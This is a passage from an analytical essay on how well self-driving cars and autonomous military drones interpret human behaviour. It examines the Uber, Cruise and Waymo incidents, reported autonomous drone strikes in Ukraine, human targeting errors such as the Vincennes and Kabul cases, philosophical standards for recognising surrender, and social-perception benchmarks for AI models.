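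Despite the speed, the forecasts for several people filled most of the free space, which made the robot far too cautious. Lu and colleagues dealt with this by having the software assume that a person who is standing still will almost certainly not start moving fast. That is reasonable in a grocery store, but a frightened person may freeze and then bolt. The researchers also saw near-misses, which they blamed on tracking errors and mismatches between the model and people's behaviour. People often changed course in response to the robot, contrary to the assumption in the 2018 work. A frightened person would presumably react far more strongly to an armed robot.

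For a car or a delivery robot, a wider forecast is useful in itself, because the machine can slow down and leave more space. A weapon has to estimate what the person intends, and the method can only keep it from being falsely certain. In the lower row of the checkpoint table, a low β leaves the probability of an attack close to what it was before the man started running. That protects a frightened man from a hasty conclusion, but it would also protect an attacker who had learned to zigzag.

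## What have accidents and battlefield uses shown?

Researchers tested their forecasting methods on calm volunteers in small rooms. On public roads and battlefields, autonomous systems have encountered people whose behaviour the designers had not planned for, and some of those people died. In each case, the system may have failed to detect the person, misinterpreted what it detected, or had no instruction to respond to it. The road cases are much easier to sort into these three categories than the military ones, because investigators had the cars' records.

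### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

The car had a laser scanner (lidar), eight radars and eleven cameras, and its system recorded no sensor faults. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was just over 100 metres away and travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). The software then classified her several times, but never as a pedestrian.

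| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
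| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old one. Without a history of movement, it usually treated her as stationary. If a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software used that history and a goal typical of the label to predict her path. Vehicles and bicycles in a lane normally travel along it, so the software predicted that she would too.

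The imaginary checkpoint software described earlier counted the same fact many times. Uber's software made the opposite mistake by discarding good evidence that something had been moving steadily sideways for about four seconds. A straight line through the woman's past positions would have led into the car's lane, and drawing it did not require information about who she was or what she wanted.

The NTSB also found that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it might have predicted from Herzberg's speed that she would cross if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Crossing there was illegal and signs prohibited it, but it was not strange. The central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a path. The city later counted 66 pedestrians on that stretch in one day, although a concert nearby may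 have raised the number.

The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then, avoiding Herzberg would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. The design also withheld emergency braking for one second, without alerting the operator, to give the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the permitted braking could not prevent the collision, and the design did not allow hard braking just to soften one. The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

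The system detected Herzberg but misinterpreted her for more than four seconds, and it had no useful response once its prediction was right. Better recognition would have addressed the misinterpretation, but only a change to the braking rules could address the lack of a useful response.

By a rough calculation, the car had enough time to stop. It could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's own braking limits, and it was still about 46 metres away 2.5 seconds before the impact. According to the NTSB, the operator could probably have prevented or softened the crash too, but was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up only about a second before the collision.

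Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might also have saved Herzberg, but Uber's design switched it off whenever the self-driving system was on. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movement, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed. Emergency braking of this kind only has to recognise a pedestrian on a collision course, which is much simpler than inferring intent.

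Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even if a collision was unavoidable. The company told investigators that the new version would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before impact, Fortune (2019) reports. That result is encouraging for this crash, but engineers who know what went wrong can fix one case without making the system much better at the next unfamiliar one.

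### The Cruise car that moved off again

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, and fled. The taxi hit her and stopped, then moved off with her trapped underneath.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the taxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before the impact. The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which its fallback action was to pull over to the kerb.

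Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the taxi dragged the pedestrian the 20 feet (6 metres) at 7.7 mph. A side camera captured her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. It also miscalculated the taxi's position, so it did not detect that the taxi was already in the lane beside the kerb.

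Exponent found no problem with the sensors, so this was mainly a failure of interpretation, although losing track of a person whose legs are in view is close to a failure of detection. The response made sense for the collision the software had inferred, because a car that stays in the middle of the road after a minor side impact may cause another crash.

The software had also tracked the woman correctly moments earlier. To infer where she was, it had to connect her disappearance from view with the collision that had just happened. A human driver who had seen someone land in front of the car would presumably have kept it stopped and got out to look. The taxi was already stationary, so there was no need for a quick decision.

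This analysis deserves some caution because Cruise commissioned it and the company's candour was itself in dispute. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise at first told some regulators that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, but did not mention the dragging. Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly on the ground that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash, according to a statement by Cruise.

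### Waymo and the school buses

A stopped American school bus ought to be an easier test than a surrender, because the bus uses a standard signal, whereas infantry who surrender often have to improvise theirs. The bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm when children may be about to cross, and traffic must wait until the signals stop. A car only has to recognise the signal and obey it, without predicting what any child will do.

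Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, has had repeated trouble with school buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that oversees vehicle safety and recalls, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped bus in Atlanta the month before, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, according to Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo.

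Waymo refused to suspend service. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company said a software problem could make its cars slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on, and that an update had made them better than human drivers in these situations. Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA (2025) says all affected cars had received the fix by 17 November, and lists 12 citations and no collisions.

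A car that slows for a bus and then carries on has probably detected the bus. It may have misinterpreted the signals because it lost track of them, or it may have recognised them but responded wrongly because it followed a rule that let it go too soon. Waymo's description fits either explanation.

The cars kept passing buses after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the best-documented incident, which happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that had its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still extended.

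In this incident the car was right to stop and ask, and the person who answered misread the situation. But Waymo's designers had built the system so that this answer could release the car while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the same bus.

Investigators added another Austin incident on 25 March to the inquiry (Audacy, 2026). On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new review of 2,895 Waymo cars to check whether the recall had fixed the defect. NHTSA said most of the incidents had occurred after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars (KSEV Radio, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

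Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Later changes may have worked, but a citation requires somebody to notice the offence and act on it, and schools are closed for much of the summer. In late 2025, Waymo also counted fewer citations than the school district counted incidents.

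Another investigation concerns a Waymo car that hit a student near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The Santa Monica Daily Press reports that NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough given how close it was to the school. A careful driver slows down near a school even when no child is in the road, because one might run out.

None of these cases tests whether a car can follow a police officer's hand signals or find its way through an emergency scene. Both are probably harder than responding correctly to a school bus, since the signals vary and may contradict the traffic lights.

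### How often robotaxis injure people

Waymo says that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). This presumably means that Waymo's cars have one such crash for every twelve that human drivers have over the same distance. If the figure is roughly right, replacing human drivers with these cars would prevent many injuries, despite the school bus incidents.

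Waymo itself gave the figure, while announcing a recall. A fair comparison with human drivers also has to match the roads, the weather and the definition of an injury, because robotaxis operate only in selected areas and human drivers go everywhere. The figure covers only Waymo's cars, so it is weak evidence of how safe Uber's test cars or Cruise's taxis were.

A low injury rate does not show that the cars understand people well, either. A car that detects what is around it in every direction, keeps to the speed limit and brakes whenever someone comes close will avoid many collisions without inferring what anyone intends. The rate also leaves out every illegal pass of a school bus, because none injured anyone.

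Uber's record shows that a crash count can reveal little about a rare situation. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. The Uber car struck a bent bollard in one and a parked car in another, after the operator had swerved. In the other two, a passing pedestrian vandalised a stationary car. None of the cars hit a pedestrian. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times.

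The school-bus violations should also be compared with those of human drivers. Austin's school district reported thousands of illegal passes in the 2025–26 school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. But there are far more human drivers, so the comparison should use illegal passes per encounter with a school bus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people passed illegally 5,000 times in 5 million encounters, or once in every 1,000. Waymo's 19 incidents would then be almost twice the human rate if its cars had 10,000 encounters, but about a fifth of the human rate if they had 100,000.

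### The drones near Bakhmut

No official investigation of the military cases is available. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a test from about two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a designated area before switching on what he called "Terminator mode", according to SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026).

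Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that the drones had no connection to their operators and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Ukraine has not confirmed the test and officially fields no autonomous weapons, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Kokhanovskyy makes drones for a living and was speaking at a press event, so he had a commercial reason to make them sound formidable. But the results he described are modest for ten drones, which makes his story somewhat more believable. He has not said publicly what each of the ten hit.

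The account also does not establish what the drones detected, how they classified it, or how long they took to attack. The soldiers may have been firing, sleeping, lying wounded or holding up their hands when they were attacked. Being wounded or holding up their hands could have made them hors de combat. The piloted drones arrived after the soldiers had died, and the bodies could not show what they had been doing just before the attack.

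It is therefore impossible to say whether the drones misinterpreted anyone's behaviour. If Kokhanovskyy's description is literally true, though, their task did not require them to interpret behaviour, and no gesture could have stopped them.

Choosing carefully where to use an autonomous weapon could reduce the danger to civilians, since almost everyone on a front line may be a combatant. But a soldier who wants to surrender is also likely to be there.

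### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

The fullest account is Kramer's (2026) New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, which relies on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage. They say that people programmed the drone to fly to a specific petrol station, and that near the end of the flight its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it was trained to recognise. The drone hit a wall before reaching the target.

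Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives the evidence for calling the drone autonomous. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They also carried small Nvidia computers, which Ukrainian officials say were unencrypted and contained images of the terrain and code showing which objects to attack.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. A drone that flies to stored coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. Nvidia confirmed that photographs from two other drones showed its computer, but a computer with stored terrain images could be there only for navigation. The claim that the software picked its own target therefore depends mostly on the code, and the public account of that code comes from one side in the war. The published photographs did not include the wreckage of the drone that killed the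 three civilians. Still, the evidence is consistent, and nothing published so far contradicts it.

If the account is right, the drone was searching for propane tanks and failed to get around a building. Nobody has reported that it could detect bystanders or change course because of them, so there is no evidence that it misidentified Bubynets as a fighter. Kramer describes her running for her life. Almost any human observer would have understood what that meant, but a system that searches for propane tanks does not use that information.

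Even if the drone had recognised the propane tanks and reached them, the attack would have been dangerous, because the drone would have exploded at a petrol station in a city. Local air-defence officials say that Russia has been testing such drones on civilian objects, including petrol pumps and propane tanks, and on military recruitment centres. If the station was a civilian object, the attack was unlawful from the moment people chose that target, regardless of what the software did.

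Kramer reports that some experts draw the opposite lesson. They argue that future weapons should be required to carry AI, because a weapon that can make decisions before it strikes is safer than a shell that can't. That could be true of a drone that breaks off its attack when it detects people near its target. But the reported design in Zaporizhzhia decided only what to hit.

### Comparing the cases

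The table uses the January 2026 incident for Waymo, and the two military rows depend on the accounts above being correct.

| Case | What the system inferred | Time available | Action | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | A vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, mostly outside the car's path | 5.6 seconds | Almost no braking | Misinterpretation, then a wrong response |
| Cruise | A side impact | No deadline once stationary | Pulled over | Misinterpretation |
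| Waymo | Possibly a school bus with active signals | No deadline once stationary | Asked a person, then drove on | A person's misinterpretation, which the car acted on |
| Bakhmut | Unknown | Unknown | Attacked soldiers and a truck | Unknown, but no reported response to surrender |
| Zaporizhzhia | Probably propane tanks | Unknown | Hit a wall and exploded | Poor navigation, and no reported response to bystanders |

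The errors in the three road cases came from what the software or a person concluded and from what designers had decided should happen next. Neither sensors nor processing speed was the main problem in any of them. The Uber car had several seconds to brake gently, and the other two cars were already standing still, so a faster computer would have helped little.

The road failures were also fairly basic. Nobody had to guess a hidden motive to predict that a woman crossing a road would keep going, or that a person who had just gone under a car was still there. These cases are poor evidence about how well machines handle subtle behaviour, but they do show that a system can have the information it needs and lose it between one stage of processing and the next.

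Uber, Cruise and Waymo designed their cars to avoid hurting people, so engineers could compare what each car did with what it should have done and fix the difference. By contrast, nothing in the accounts of Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia suggests that anyone designed the military drones to recognise surrender or avoid bystanders. On those accounts, killing a man with his hands up near Bakhmut would not have counted as an error.

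### The cases nobody reports

These cases became public for different reasons. A death on a public road brought in federal investigators, and buses in Austin carry cameras that record passing traffic. A manufacturer chose to talk publicly about Bakhmut. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian investigators had unexploded drones to examine and good reason to publicise what they found.

Nobody outside the two armies knows how many attacks autonomous drones have carried out, so the list of known incidents can't show how often these attacks kill civilians. Three deaths in 10 attacks would imply a very different weapon from three in 10,000. The list also lacks reports of successful restraint. If a drone broke off an attack because its software recognised a white flag, the soldier it spared might never know the reason and so couldn't report it.

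The cases also cannot show whether autonomous drones are more or less dangerous to civilians than piloted ones. That would require counting the people each kind of drone harmed on comparable missions. Small Wars Journal warns that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny.

According to Meduza, Ukraine has been testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, and by late August 2026 nobody had reported any deaths from them. There may have been none, but if the drones send back no video, even the people who launched them might not know whether they had killed anyone.

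## Do people read these signs better, and what standard should a machine meet?

Public evidence of how people misread one another in combat is better than evidence of how autonomous weapons misread people, because armed forces sometimes investigate their mistakes and publish the findings.

### The airliner over the Gulf

During a gun battle with Iranian speedboats on 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, the most sophisticated air-defence system of its day. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared what the crew believed with the sensor data on the Aegis tapes.

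The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used, and flew towards the ship. An operator picked up a military identification code and reported an F-14 fighter. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator's equipment was still set to read signals from the area around the airfield. According to *The Fog of War*, by the US Navy historian Samuel Cox (2018), a sailor looked for the flight in a timetable but missed it, partly because it had left 27 minutes late and the airport was in another time zone. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge this.

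The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat. In the last 20 to 30 seconds of that time, he heard reports that the aircraft was descending, as if to attack, but the ship's system showed it climbing the whole time. The investigators, who took advice from navy doctors, suspected "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort information to fit. They concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's system.

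Cox instead attributes the false reports to a mix-up over track numbers. The ship's computer had given the airliner a new number and reassigned its old one to an American jet that was descending far away. When the captain asked about the old number, he was correctly told what the jet was doing. *The Vicennes incident* examines the same possibility, but the 1988 investigators thought that an operator had misread the display or that someone had mistaken range figures for altitude. If Cox is right, part of the error came from the way the ship's computer labelled its data.

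The investigators found no negligence. But Cox notes that the captain had taken the ship into Iranian waters against standing orders, and that commanders of other ships nearby had correctly judged the aircraft to be civilian. The commander of the USS Sides saw that the aircraft was climbing and gave off no signals typical of an F-14. He kept this to himself because he assumed the Vincennes had better information.

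Better technology has not ended such mistakes. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter jet after mistaking it for a cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

### Kabul, Gaza and Khowst

On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. A suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops at the city's airport three days earlier. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* describes how a team in Qatar made a series of assumptions over eight hours.

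The team was following a white Toyota Corolla. Analysts saw the driver load heavy, jug-like objects and feared that they were bomb material, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. Cooper and Schmitt (2021) report that the objects were probably water bottles and that the driver was an aid worker. The drone's operators then spent up to five minutes watching the courtyard where he parked. They had to be reasonably certain of their target, according to ABC13's *US military admits it killed 10 civilians, targeted wrong vehicle*. The Washington Times (2021) reports that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the strike, although analysts could easily have missed the child.

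The Air Force's inspector general blamed the Kabul strike on mistakes in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. He found no breach of the law, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021), and warned against drawing conclusions about other strikes from this one. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues instead that his account raises doubts about the methods behind the whole drone programme.

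On 15 December 2023, Israeli soldiers in Gaza City killed three Israeli hostages who had escaped their captors. The men had taken off their shirts, and one carried a white cloth on a stick. According to the Israeli military's inquiry, a soldier took them for a threat and opened fire, killing two. The third ran into a building and called for help in Hebrew. A commander ordered the troops to stop shooting, but soldiers who had not heard the order killed him when he came out.

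The military said the shooting broke its rules of engagement. Fear and the expectation of an ambush may explain the first shots, but the white cloth was about as clear a signal as anyone could give. The main failure was that the soldiers disregarded a rule they already had, and an order then did not reach everyone.

Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, describes a mistake he made in August 2009 in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. His platoon was 20 hours into a firefight and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They shot at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

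All his information was wrong in the same way, so his reasoning is hard to fault. Exhaustion may have contributed, and people who had just heard that the enemy was near would be more likely to see any movement as hostile. In that case the snipers and the machine-gunners were not giving him independent evidence.

### The case for weapons without fear

The roboticist Ronald Arkin treats such failures as a reason to build autonomous weapons. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argues that a robot can wait longer before firing because it has no need to protect itself, and that designers can leave out fear and anger. He also thinks that robots could avoid the scenario fulfilment that investigators suspected on the Vincennes.

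The law professor Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that machines will eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers do. He says that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who perceives accurately and controls fear and anger, and that no such soldier exists.

Heller discusses an example from Human Rights Watch, in which a frightened mother runs after two children playing with toy guns near a soldier. The organisation expects a human soldier to recognise the mother's fear and the children's game. Heller concedes that a person would understand the scene better than a machine if the guns looked real and the mother shouted nothing that explained them. But a terrified recruit who had not slept for 36 hours and had recently seen a friend die might well shoot.

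Heller supports this with experiments on how people decide whether to shoot:

- American military cadets mistook tools for guns more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing.
- Soldiers who had done 49 minutes of demanding mental work were 16 per cent more likely to shoot at a target by mistake.
- In a study of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets, 59 per cent were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants.

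This is good evidence that soldiers often fall short of the ideal. It does not show how a machine would perform, because none of these experiments tested one.

### How much of the error is emotion?

One of Heller's examples is close to the problem of surrender. Researchers made police officers anxious and had them decide whether to shoot suspects who either had a gun or were surrendering. The anxious officers got almost 20 per cent of these decisions wrong and, by the researchers' interpretation, shot about one in five surrendering suspects. Calmer officers made a little over half as many errors, so anxiety accounted for nearly half of the anxious officers' mistakes.

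People make some errors without strong emotion. When operators of the Patriot air-defence system had to decide whether aircraft on a screen were friendly, they gave too much weight to what they saw first, so the same information led to different decisions depending on the order in which it arrived. The team in Qatar may have been anxious about the troops at the airport, but it was in no danger itself, and its assumptions built up over eight hours.

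A machine such as the checkpoint software would not be afraid, but its priors would still affect its judgement, and it could calculate correctly and still recommend killing an aid worker. Suppose, with invented figures, that intelligence gave the white Corolla an even chance of carrying a bomb. Two independent suspicious signs, each three times as common among bombers as among other drivers, would raise the probability to 90 per cent. If only one such car in 1,000 carried a bomb, the same two signs would raise it to less than 1 per cent.

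The Vincennes's procedures also had an expectation built in, since they classed the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone mentioned an F-14. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior American military officer, reviewed the investigation and thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 report. He also doubted that the false altitude reports had determined the decision to fire. If Crowe was right, an autonomous system with the same default could have read the altitude correctly and still fired.

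Machines can learn human biases too. If the cadets in Heller's example labelled the training images, software might learn to mistake tools for guns in the same circumstances. Other machine errors would be strange in a person. The Uber car, for example, discarded a woman's past positions whenever it reclassified her.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

In 2015 American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan, killing dozens of civilians. Heller writes that the forces took the building's arches as confirmation that it was a Taliban base because a nearby base had similar ones, even though arches are common in the region. A machine that had learned the same rule could make this mistake at every arched building it was sent to.

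Errors are correlated when one makes another more likely. Suppose soldiers wrongly fire on 5 per cent of people who surrender, and a machine wrongly fires on 2 per cent. The machine is better if each acts alone. But if two soldiers must agree before firing, and their errors are independent, they will wrongly fire on only 0.25 per cent. Two identical machines with the same view of the scene would still wrongly fire on 2 per cent, because the second would repeat the first one's mistakes.

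An average error rate can also hide which people are killed. The machine's errors might all involve people who wave a green cloth, because its training data contained only white ones. It would shoot everyone with a green cloth, while soldiers would shoot 5 per cent of them. This would continue wherever the army used the software until someone noticed. An enemy could discover the error before the army did and provoke it deliberately.

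Human errors are often correlated as well. The Vincennes crew largely accepted the F-14 report, and Heller cites research on groupthink, the tendency of close-knit groups under stress to seek agreement. But in two of the four cases, somebody nearby read the situation correctly. An officer on the Vincennes suggested that the aircraft was a commercial flight, the captain of the Sides recognised it as one, and the commander in Gaza ordered his troops to stop. None of this prevented the deaths, so independent judgement helps only if it reaches the person about to fire and that person acts on it.

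When an army finds a mistake in shared software, it can correct every copy, which is faster and more reliable than retraining thousands of soldiers. But the same update can also spread a new mistake to every machine overnight. No army has published the error rates needed to tell how these effects balance out in autonomous weapons.

### Judgement in close combat

Ramos draws the opposite conclusion from his mistake in 2009. He thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have helped him, but that it should not have made the decision. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. But in close combat on the ground, enemies hide among civilians and deliberately mislead whoever is watching. A figure at an upstairs window may be hanging out laundry or preparing to fire. Ramos argues that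 soldiers can use context and social cues to infer what that person intends, and that more data and computing power will not give a machine the same judgement.

His point about deception is strong, because an enemy can change its behaviour faster than an army can collect new training examples. His contrast between sky and street is less convincing, because more than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf in 1988, and the Vincennes crew misread one of them from a radar track. Human judgement also failed in his own case, despite elite troops, radio intercepts and air support. The case does support a separate argument about responsibility, since he immediately told his commander that the decision had been his.

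An experiment could settle much of this dispute. Researchers could give soldiers and machines the same staged scenes, with only the information available at the time, and make the soldiers as tired and frightened as is ethical. Some of the actors would have to invent new ways to surrender or deceive. If machines still wrongly fired and wrongly held fire less often than the soldiers, Ramos's claim about judgement would be hard to maintain. If the machines' advantage disappeared once the actors improvised, Heller's prediction would look doubtful for ground combat.

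Famous disasters cannot replace such a comparison, because they leave out every soldier who recognised a surrender and held fire.

### Which soldiers should a machine match?

Even a good comparison would leave open how well a machine must perform. Sparrow sets out three possible standards for recognising surrender.

The lowest standard is how soldiers actually perform in the field, including those who are careless or do not bother to check. Sparrow names Arkin as its defender, although Arkin was writing about choosing targets in general. This standard suits consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, because replacing soldiers with a machine that makes fewer mistakes would save lives.

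A higher standard is to match soldiers who make every reasonable effort to find out whether the enemy has surrendered. This standard fits Kantian and other duty-based views, which hold that an army must respect people's claims even when ignoring them would produce a better overall outcome. On these views, an army owes a surrendering soldier at least as much care when it sends a robot instead of a person. The words "should be recognized" in Article 41 seem closest to this standard.

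The most demanding standard is near-perfection. A careful soldier who misses a surrender may deserve no blame, but the person he shot still had a right not to be attacked. People have limited eyesight and attention, whereas a machine's ability to recognise things has no obvious upper limit. Sparrow therefore thinks machines should arguably meet this standard, but does not choose among the three.

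A machine can pass the first standard but fail the second. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 soldiers try to surrender. Ordinary troops would wrongly shoot 100 of them, the machine would shoot 60, and troops taking every reasonable care would shoot 30.

| Standard | Wrongly shot, out of 1,000 | Does the machine pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers as they actually perform | 100 | Yes |
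| Soldiers who take every reasonable care | 30 | No |
| Near-perfection | Close to 0 | No |

Replacing ordinary troops with this machine would save 40 people, so a consequentialist has good reason to accept it if those troops are the only alternative. But if the army could train its soldiers to be careful at a reasonable cost, using the machine instead would kill 30 more people than careful soldiers would. Someone with a duty-based view could add that an army should not benefit from its own negligence by comparing the machine with troops it failed to train.

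A consequentialist would also have to count effects outside the battle. Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they could make governments more willing to go to war, because fewer of their own soldiers would die. If a machine halved wrongful killings in each war but led to twice as many similar wars, the total number of wrongful killings would stay the same.

Heller says that machines should be judged by whether they comply with the law as well as human soldiers do, and that even most critics accept this. But a footnote quotes critics who ask for more, including two who compare machines with "a competent and conscientious human soldier". Much of Heller's evidence concerns soldiers who are exhausted, angry or biased. This evidence lowers the standard set by human soldiers in general, but it is less relevant to the standard set by conscientious ones, except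 where even they can't overcome these problems.

Taking every reasonable care may also require more of a machine than of a person. The investigators excused the captain of the Vincennes partly because he believed an attacker was minutes away from his crew. A drone with no crew or troops to protect could have kept watching the aircraft climb.

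## How can a machine's understanding of people be tested?

Researchers usually test a machine's understanding of people with a benchmark, a fixed set of images or videos with questions whose answers they already know. They can find out whether a pedestrian was going to cross by watching the rest of the video. But they have to ask people what a glance or a gesture meant, so for such questions the score measures agreement with human judgement, including its mistakes.

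### Social scenes

*Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 AI models with human judgements of 250 three-second videos of everyday social behaviour. At least ten volunteers rated each video on questions such as how close together the people were and whether they were communicating. The researchers tried to predict the average ratings from each model's internal representation of the video. They fitted the prediction on 200 videos and tested it on the other 50.

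Many vision models predicted ratings of the physical scene, such as its size, about as well as the volunteers agreed with one another. They were much worse at predicting whether people were acting together. Language models predicted the social ratings best, but they worked from captions written by people who had already watched the videos and decided what was happening in them.

Some of the missing information was simple. Qin and Isik (2025), in *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, described each person in these videos with six numbers, three for position and three for the direction the person faced. Those numbers predicted the ratings almost as well as the positions of 45 joints did. The joint positions were better than 99 per cent of the vision models at predicting whether two people were facing each other.

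Training can close much of the gap that Garcia and colleagues measured, as Garcia and Isik (2025) showed in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*. They collected 49,484 judgements from volunteers, who picked the odd one out of three videos, and adjusted fewer than 2 per cent of the values in several vision models to fit these judgements. On new videos, the best model reached 81 per cent of the highest score possible given the volunteers' disagreements with one another.

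A model could match ratings of finished clips and still be bad at deciding what to do while a scene unfolds. *AIRIS* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 models on this with 8,000 questions about 357 first-person videos from places such as markets, shops and workplaces. For most questions, the models saw only the video up to the moment of the question. Experts had marked the earliest moment when the other person's intention became clear, and the right answer before then was "insufficient evidence".

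The best model overall, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 94 per cent on noticing social cues, such as where someone was looking or pointing, but 57 per cent on intentions. It named a specific intention in 42 per cent of the cases where it should have waited. Averages for families of models ranged from 26 to 51 per cent. Letting models reason at length before answering did not help overall and reduced accuracy on the questions that rewarded waiting. A weapon that made the same error might classify a man's movement as "throwing" while his arms were still halfway up.

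Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a model got its entire response right, including whether to step in, what kind of action to take and exactly what to do. The best of 45 models scored 14.7 per cent, barely better than a model would do by never stepping in, which is right whenever the correct response is to do nothing. Several models scored exactly 14.4 per cent, and their other results fit this passive pattern.

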